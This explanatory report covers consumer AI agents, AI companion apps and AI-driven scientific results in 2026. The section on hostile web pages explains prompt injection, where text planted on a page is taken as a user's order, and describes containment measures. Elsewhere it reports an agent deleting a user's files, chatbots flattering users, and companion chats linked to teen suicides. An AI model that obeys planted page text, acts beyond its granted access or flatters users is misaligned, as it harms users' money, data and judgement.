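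OpenAI is also moving into household finances. In May, more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT の新しい家計・資産管理機能* (2026). Since October, Americans on the free plan have been able to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT.

### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software that turns the text into actions. The software runs a loop. It gives the model the user's goal and the current screen, as a picture or as the code behind the page. The model chooses one action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The software carries out the action and gives the model the new screen. The model checks whether the action worked, then chooses the next one. The loop ends when the model judges the task finished or needs the user's permission.

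Muse and dots run this loop on a cloud computer with its own browser, so they can continue after the user closes the app. Google's Gemini can operate food-delivery and taxi apps inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps for people*). Where another company cooperates, an agent can exchange data directly with its service instead of operating its app or website on screen. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps this way, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A direct connection is usually more reliable because the agent doesn't have to find the right button on a page that may have changed.

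### Why long errands fail

Booking a trip can easily take 50 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^50. That is 36% for an agent that is 98% reliable per step, and 95% for one that is 99.9% reliable. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success. An agent has an even chance of finishing 34 steps with a 2% error rate per step, and 69 steps with a 1% error rate.

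Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them. Only 0.2% of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Checking can therefore matter as much as getting each step right the first time.

Agents can't always repair their mistakes, however. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may carry out every later step perfectly without detecting the mistake. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email or buying a non-refundable ticket. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

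### Tests of computer use and customer service

The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs and web browsers. People completed about 72% of them, and the best model in 2024 completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test, slightly above the human score. The tasks run on a prepared machine, though, where no real money is at stake and no online shop tries to block the agent.

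*τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model can act as a customer service representative, following company rules while helping a simulated customer return an item or change a booking. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks, but only about 25% when it had to succeed at the same task eight times in a row. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model was evidently reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others, so a user who learned which tasks it handled well could get more out of it than the average suggests.

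Later models score close to the maximum on tests of this kind. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecoms part of τ-bench's successor. But the agents in these tests worked for the company and had direct access to its records. A customer's agent has to deal with many companies, few of which will have prepared for it.

### Do people let agents buy things?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. People represented by a stronger model got better prices on average, but those with the weaker model did not notice that they were doing worse, which suggests that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they got a good deal. The participants were colleagues at an AI company trading in a friendly market,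 so the experiment doesn't show how agents would fare against professional sellers.

Evidence on demand is mixed. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, took its success as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases. But Sandle (2026), in *AI shopping agents are reaching retailers*, wrote that Black Friday figures suggest people are much more willing to let AI find products than buy them. Muse's popularity is compatible with those figures, since someone can use it every day without letting it buy anything.

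Agents may also be useful mainly for work that people would never have thought to ask for. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, was sceptical of agents until she set up a dot, gave it no instructions and began receiving observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is one reviewer's experience, but shopping statistics would not measure this kind of usefulness.

### Permission from the other side

An agent needs permission from its user, and perhaps also from the website it uses. Resy, a restaurant booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on Amazon's site for users. A federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, reasoning that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

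Online shops have commercial reasons to object to agents, because they earn money from advertisements and suggestions that an agent can ignore, and they learn from what customers look at. Still, some large companies are preparing for agents. Google has announced a commerce protocol, a common set of rules for purchases by agents, and Walmart planned "Agent Profiles" for November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026). In Germany, OpenAI launched dots with four partners, including the price-comparison site Check24 and the online grocer Knuspr, according to iBusiness' *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots* (2026).

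If agreements of this kind become the usual way for agents to get access to shops, an agent will work best at the shops its maker has signed up. Its user might then miss a better offer elsewhere, however capable the model is.

### Mistakes, privacy and hostile web pages

Companies limit the damage an agent can do mainly by having it ask the user before it does anything important. OpenAI's payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, shows the shop, items, total and payment method, and the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. At many shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, and Muse never receives the real card number.

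Users who approve a purchase will find it harder to blame the provider for a mistake they could have seen on the screen. It is less clear who should pay for other errors, such as when the agent misunderstands the cancellation terms. Link covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible purchases. That would help someone who received a jumper in the wrong size, but a flight booked for the wrong day is harder to undo.

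Asking users for approval more often isn't always safer. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start to approve without reading. Muse therefore lets low-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them and asks again only about sensitive ones, which works only if it can distinguish between the two.

Privacy is a bigger concern with agents than with chatbots because an agent is more useful the more it can see, including email, calendars and bank accounts. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises not to share conversations with its advertising systems. It may use them to train its models unless the user opts out. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Meta acknowledges that it could technically access the data on a user's virtual machine, although its policy forbids this. Meta planned a version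 by the end of 2026 in which only the user would hold the key, so the company could not read the data.

Agents are also vulnerable to what security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of input, so it can mistake text planted on a page for an order from the user. Better training makes these attacks less likely to succeed, but nobody has a method that stops all of them, so designers also try to limit what an agent can do after a successful attack. On Muse's virtual machine, a separate agent called Sentinel decides whether to let each action reach the internet, block it or require the user's approval. A single-use card also limits losses, since a thief who obtained it could not spend more than the user had approved.

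### Who pays the agent?

Muse has no advertisements. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for heavy users and that most people should need only the free tier. He also said Meta was exploring income from commerce. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026).

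That is a demanding target. Meta's third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, annualized, is about $71 for each daily user of its apps. Muse could match that if 30% of its users paid $20 a month, but this is hard to reconcile with Wang's remark about the free tier. If Muse earned only a 3% commission on sales, the average user would have to spend nearly $2,400 a year through it.

Commissions could lead an agent to act against its user's interests. Suppose one shop sells a television for $500 and pays no commission, while another sells the same television for $520 and pays 5%. The agent's maker earns $26 by sending the user to the second shop, and the user loses $20. A search page shows advertisements beside rival links, but an agent may present a single product, and its user delegated the search to avoid looking at the others. A company that did this openly would lose customers, but the *Project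 Deal* result suggests that many would not notice.

Sellers can also influence an agent without paying its maker. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had models shop in a simulated store and found that a product's position on the page affected whether they chose it. Small changes to a product's description could also give it a much larger share of sales. Sellers could gain a lot from such changes because different agents tend to pick the same products. In tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, when one agent picked a product, at least one other agent also picked it 73% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). The tests covered recommendations, not purchases, and more specific requests changed some of the choices.

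A promise to stay free of advertising may not last. Altman once said that OpenAI had no plans for an advertising-based business and would rely on subscriptions, hardware and sales to companies (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*), but ChatGPT now carries advertisements. Google plans to bring agents to Search first and make money from them later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

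### Why errands use so much compute

An agent runs its model once per step, and each time the model reads everything that has happened so far. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens of screen contents and actions. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of 2.55 million. A chatbot answering one 2,000-token question would read only those 2,000 tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the agent's total.

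At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens read, the 50-step errand would cost about $20, as much as a month of Muse's cheaper subscription. Providers avoid most of this cost by storing work the model has already done. If rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the errand costs about $2.80, and a smaller model would reduce that further. A free user who ran one errand a day would still cost far more than the $71 a year that Meta earns from a typical user of its apps.

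Personal agents also run without being asked. One that checks its user's inbox every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day. If each of Muse's 5.2 million daily users started one 50-step errand a day, the models would process about 13 trillion input tokens daily. For comparison, Google's service for outside developers handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day.

OpenAI's rollout faced the same constraint. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI at first offered dots only to Pro subscribers partly because dots need so much computing power. Two months later, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge and credited efficiency improvements.

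## Who uses AI companions, and with what effects?

Companionship is a small part of what people do with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but people who use dedicated companion apps can spend hours a day on them. The best-known of these apps, Character.AI, went bankrupt in October 2026 because it earned less than it spent on computing. Randomised trials have found little average effect on loneliness, though they are too small and short to rule out serious harm to a few users.

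### The argument for artificial friends

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for AI friends in a 2025 podcast interview. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15" (FlowingData, 2025). He thought AI probably wouldn't replace meeting people in person. His figure for existing friends may be too low, since the Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 38% of American adults had at least five close friends. People who want more friends also may not want artificial ones. Justin McLeod, then head of the dating app Hinge, compared AI friends to fatty food (Fortune, 2025).

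Karandeep Anand, then chief executive of Character.AI, also said that AI friends "will not be a replacement for your real friends", according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’*. Both men suggested that people could practise on a chatbot and then get on better with other people. This implies that users should end up with more human contact, which researchers can test.

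Elon Musk predicted on X in August 2025 that xAI's companions would raise the birth rate, but he gave no evidence.

### How companions make money

Meta offers its AI characters for free inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and gains when people use those apps more, according to *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra. If the characters raised Meta's revenue by 1%, they would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, writes that xAI offers its anime-style companions, Ani and Valentine, only to subscribers of SuperGrok, which costs $30 a month. The subscription includes other features, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue the companions bring in.

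Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, has provided the fullest accounts of a companion business because its chief executive had to describe its finances under oath in bankruptcy court. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company earned $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its monthly costs were around $14 million.

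Computing took 45% of Character.AI's costs, or a little over $6 million a month. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports computing costs of $56.1 million for January to August, or about $7 million a month. By either figure, the company spent more on computing than it earned in total revenue.

The app's 12 million monthly users spent an average of two hours a day on it. If all of them used it that much every day, an hour of conversation cost about one cent in computing and earned about 0.7 cents. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day pays the same $9.99 a month as one who chats for ten minutes, so the heaviest users cost the most to serve. Advertising revenue can grow with use, but it hadn't grown enough to cover the gap.

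*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI considered its business unsustainable even without its large legal costs. The headline is too broad, since one company's failure is weak evidence about firms with other products. Character.AI had also lost its founders to Google in 2024 and about 65 technical staff to Disney shortly before the bankruptcy. But it would have needed at least two and a half times its August revenue to break even.

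Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for the app in its bankruptcy auction was a little over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. The app's buyer, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, says it will keep the app running.

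### Why estimates of demand conflict

A widely shared 2025 Harvard Business Review article ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. It relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about having an AI girlfriend than about using AI to rewrite an email. A study published that September by OpenAI and outside economists instead classified a sample of ChatGPT messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, according to Forklightning, a newsletter by one of the study's co-authors. Games and role-play accounted for another 0.4%, according to the United Nations University.

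Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found similarly low shares for Claude. An automated classifier labelled 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", a category that includes coaching and advice about other people, and less than 0.5% as companionship or role-play. These shares are a poor guide to how people use companion apps, though, because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play and allows only adult users.

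Surveys produce much larger numbers. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found that about one in three American teenagers had used AI for social interaction or relationships. Gizmodo cited this finding in its report on OpenAI's results, along with a study in which about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for "psychological support".

| Evidence | What it counts | Result |
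|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT logs, to mid-2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Claude logs, 2025 | Conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Claude logs, March and April 2026 | Conversations seeking guidance on relationships | About 0.7% |
| Common Sense Media survey, 2025 | Teenagers who have used AI socially | About 33% |
| Character.AI court filing, 2026 | People who use the app each month | 12 million |

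The surveys and the logs can both be right, because the surveys measure the share of people who use chatbots socially and the logs measure the share of messages that are social. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, and for a third of them, five of those messages are social. A survey would find that 33% of people use the chatbot socially, but only 1.7% of messages would be social. The ChatGPT study also left out users who gave their age as under 18.

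Of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, 1.9% is nearly 48 million. Character.AI, with a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, handled more than a billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. A Character.AI query may not match a ChatGPT message exactly, but most companionship probably happens outside the general chatbots that publish logs.

The 2026 figures don't show whether demand is growing. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance and 12% of those concerned relationships, which gives the 0.7% in the table. That figure measures requests for relationship advice rather than use of Claude as a companion, so it can't be compared with the 2025 share for companionship. Spending suggests a small market. At August's rate, Character.AI's subscriptions bring in about $34 million a year,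 while AI assistant apps took in $4.33 billion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025*.

### Trials lasting a few weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

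Voice chatbots at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on them than text chatbots did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot longest each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

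Because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, they could attribute average differences between the groups to those features. They set only a minimum amount of use, so the finding about heavy users is only a correlation, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

Guingrich and Graziano included such a comparison in a 21-day trial that asked 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, and it doesn't support the hope that practice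 with a chatbot improves people's social lives. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which would still matter across millions of users.

Shorter experiments are more encouraging. A conversation with a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, particularly when users feel heard, according to the research reviewed in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026). It is still unclear how daily use over months affects people.

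### People who keep using them

Studies that follow existing users are more worrying, though they are weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. Measuring the same people repeatedly can show that heavy use came before the decline, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that leads someone to talk to an AI more, see friends less and feel worse.

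Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of companion users by Liu and colleagues, which identified a group of "satisfied dependents" who reported less loneliness and more problematic use. One participant interviewed for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Interviews can show how dependence feels and might develop, but not how common it is.

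Users' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a companion is good for them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that the AI was undermining people's judgement, and users initially rated the conversations with such signs positively. Flattery may partly explain these ratings. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Claude was too ready to agree in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was excessively flattering.

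Companies can also distress users by changing or shutting down their AI companions. Users of Replika, an older companion app, reported intense feelings of loss after the company changed how their companions behaved. Character.AI's users faced the same risk when the app went up for sale.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His family sued. In early 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Parents have brought similar claims against OpenAI, whose chatbot isn't marketed as a companion.

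Chat logs disclosed in a lawsuit can show what a chatbot told a vulnerable person, but not what that person would have done without the chatbot. A settlement leaves the question of cause undecided. Lawsuits also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause harm, because people don't sue over conversations that helped them.

Trials can't settle the matter either, because they are too small to detect rare harms. If none of 981 participants suffered a given serious harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in 330, or about 37,000 of 12 million users. A finding of no average effect is therefore compatible with the families' claims.

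### Age limits and new laws

Character.AI began restricting under-18s in October 2025 and eventually ended their access to open-ended chats. 404 Media reported that Meta had closed AI Studio, its tool for making characters, to minors. It also described a Wall Street Journal investigation into sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and children. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether in January 2026. Sam Altman promised erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT by December 2025, but OpenAI missed that date.

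California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from these users. People harmed by a violation can sue.

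By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. That month, California also limited children's chatbot sessions and required independent audits of how developers protect children, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). New York went further in October, banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s from January 1, 2027. Courts there could order an offending chatbot to shut down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

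The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companions and make money from them. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. States have been quicker to go to court. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

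Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that age checks and blanket bans have worked badly on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards. Age limits are hard to apply once minors have signed up. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belong to minors, and 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale of the company's data. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive the minors' accounts.

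### Do companions need frontier models?

Character.AI's founders wanted to give everyone "personalized superintelligence". Anand dropped that aim in 2025 and relied increasingly on models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism. Users still spent two hours a day on the app. People had also grown attached to Replika when its models were far weaker than today's. Companionship doesn't depend on having the best model, though a stronger one might remember more and be better at recognising a user in danger.

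It doesn't need many data centres either. At $2 per chip-hour, $7 million a month rents about 4,800 chips, which would draw around seven megawatts in Nvidia's standard racks. Serving a billion people in the same way would take about 0.55 gigawatts, or 2 to 3% of what Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need by late 2027.

Lifelike voice and video could multiply that demand by ten. Computing would then cost about $70 a year per user, compared with the $5 or so that Character.AI was earning.

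## Is AI making scientific discoveries?

AI made major discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. It also improved hurricane forecasts. Medicine has gained much less so far. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and faster discovery can remove only part of the decade or so it takes to develop a new drug.

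### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision* quotes his main forecast, that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected it to eliminate most cancer, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan.

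That forecast has no calendar date because its five to ten years begin only when the geniuses arrive. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that they might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026). That September he said that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which is easier to check.

OpenAI was more cautious in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026. The company was "pretty confident" that its systems would make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond, but admitted it could be wrong. It didn't define "very small" or "more significant". The forecast was far too low, at least in mathematics.

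Google DeepMind has a longer record in biology than either company. Its AlphaFold 2 model predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Demis Hassabis, who later shared half of a Nobel Prize for that work, founded Isomorphic Labs inside Alphabet in 2021 to turn it into medicines. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit with DNA and with the small molecules that make up most pills. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), Isomorphic's own software estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists choose which molecules to make. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that this software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins.

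### A proof in 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that, if true, limits how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was published as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

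The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, in which both he and Claude played a large role. By his account, Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them to the primes. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. He singled out Claude's suggestion of how many times to repeat a key construction, a number he had not expected. His timeline runs less than six weeks, from a result OpenAI announced on October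 6 to November 16.

The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. That is plausible for this proof, but experts have not had to guide every important result. Most of the more than 370 results that OpenAI released on October 6 came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Forecasters have also underestimated what AI can do in mathematics. A week before Alpöge's announcement, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

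People do not yet understand much of this work. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's summary read as if "an insane person" had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems, but it relies on 13 assumptions that it leaves to the Lean code. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that almost nobody had understood any of OpenAI's October proofs when they appeared. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems and could not read OpenAI's paper on it without AI help. A proof like this settles whether a statement is true, but mathematicians can't reuse its ideas until somebody explains them.

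### Faster algorithms, mostly on paper

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. MRI scanners and mobile phones depend on it. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about N log N operations for N samples. OpenAI's October release included an AI-generated method that needs slightly fewer, though only in a "VERY theoretical sense" (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*).

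On November 24 OpenAI proved almost exactly how many operations are needed to compute a Fourier transform. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result counts steps that each form a weighted sum of two earlier values. For N samples, about N times the square root of log N steps are enough, and no method can use fewer. With a million samples, the multiplier of N falls from about 20 to about 4.5, so the new method could be at most four or five times faster. It may be no faster in practice, because the count ignores the time a computer spends moving data, and OpenAI has not shown how large the method's fixed overheads are.

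The human contribution to the Fourier results is harder to determine. OpenAI's paper credits earlier constructions by online contributors, and a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the Lean proof on a personal computer, where it took about four hours to compile. But OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematics papers since May. The October papers came from an unreleased internal model, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and the company warned that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

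Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were more open about their work on minimum spanning trees. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. An algorithm has to look at every possible link, so it can't run faster than "linear time", meaning time proportional to the number of links. Researchers had known a linear-time method since the 1990s, but it relied on random choices. On November 23 the three published a linear-time method that makes no random choices.

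According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas behind their algorithm "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Before the end of the month, other researchers had cited the algorithm in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and according to Quanta Magazine the share that use it is probably much higher.

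### Forecasts that the weather checks

AI hurricane forecasts can be checked within days. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The extra day gives people more time to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

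Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead, but only matched them on storm strength, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). The size of the advantage could change, because part of one season contains few storms, but the centre's forecasters would have little reason to rely on a model that did no better than their older ones. The model learned from records of past weather, and its success is an advance in prediction. Scientists still have to work out whether it has learned anything new about how hurricanes behave.

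### A disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists developed from a bacterial defence against viruses. The search took almost 20,000 agent-hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude does not train on users' transcripts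 and that the company's biology team cannot see them, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

Anthropic's reply addresses the suspicion that the Copenhagen work leaked into the search, but not Mestre's point about human guidance. If the agents found the system independently, they showed real ability even if the Copenhagen team was first. But the result is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone if Anthropic's biologists told them where to look.

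Whoever found the system, nobody knew what it did as of early October. Searching a database can turn up an unusual group of genes, but biologists have to test the genes in living cells to learn what they do.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug companies test a candidate drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2, and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

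The drug candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027. It is a doubtful example of AI design because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered".

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is a clearer case because AI helped choose both the protein it targets and the molecule itself. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients with a lung-scarring disease, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but each of the trial's four groups had fewer than 20 patients. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) covers Insilico and other companies.

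Other AI drug candidates have failed. One company dropped a drug in phase 1, and another drug failed in the first part of phase 2. Most drug candidates fail, so two failures don't show that AI's are worse than usual, and too few of them have finished trials to show that they are better.

Isomorphic Labs has not begun human trials. On November 17, it announced $5 billion in new funding and reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

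### Why proofs come faster than cures

Fast, reliable checking lets an AI system find a correct answer among many failed attempts. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. Five thousand independent attempts then have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which Lean can identify. Developers can also train models on problems that a computer marks, without waiting for a person to read the answers.

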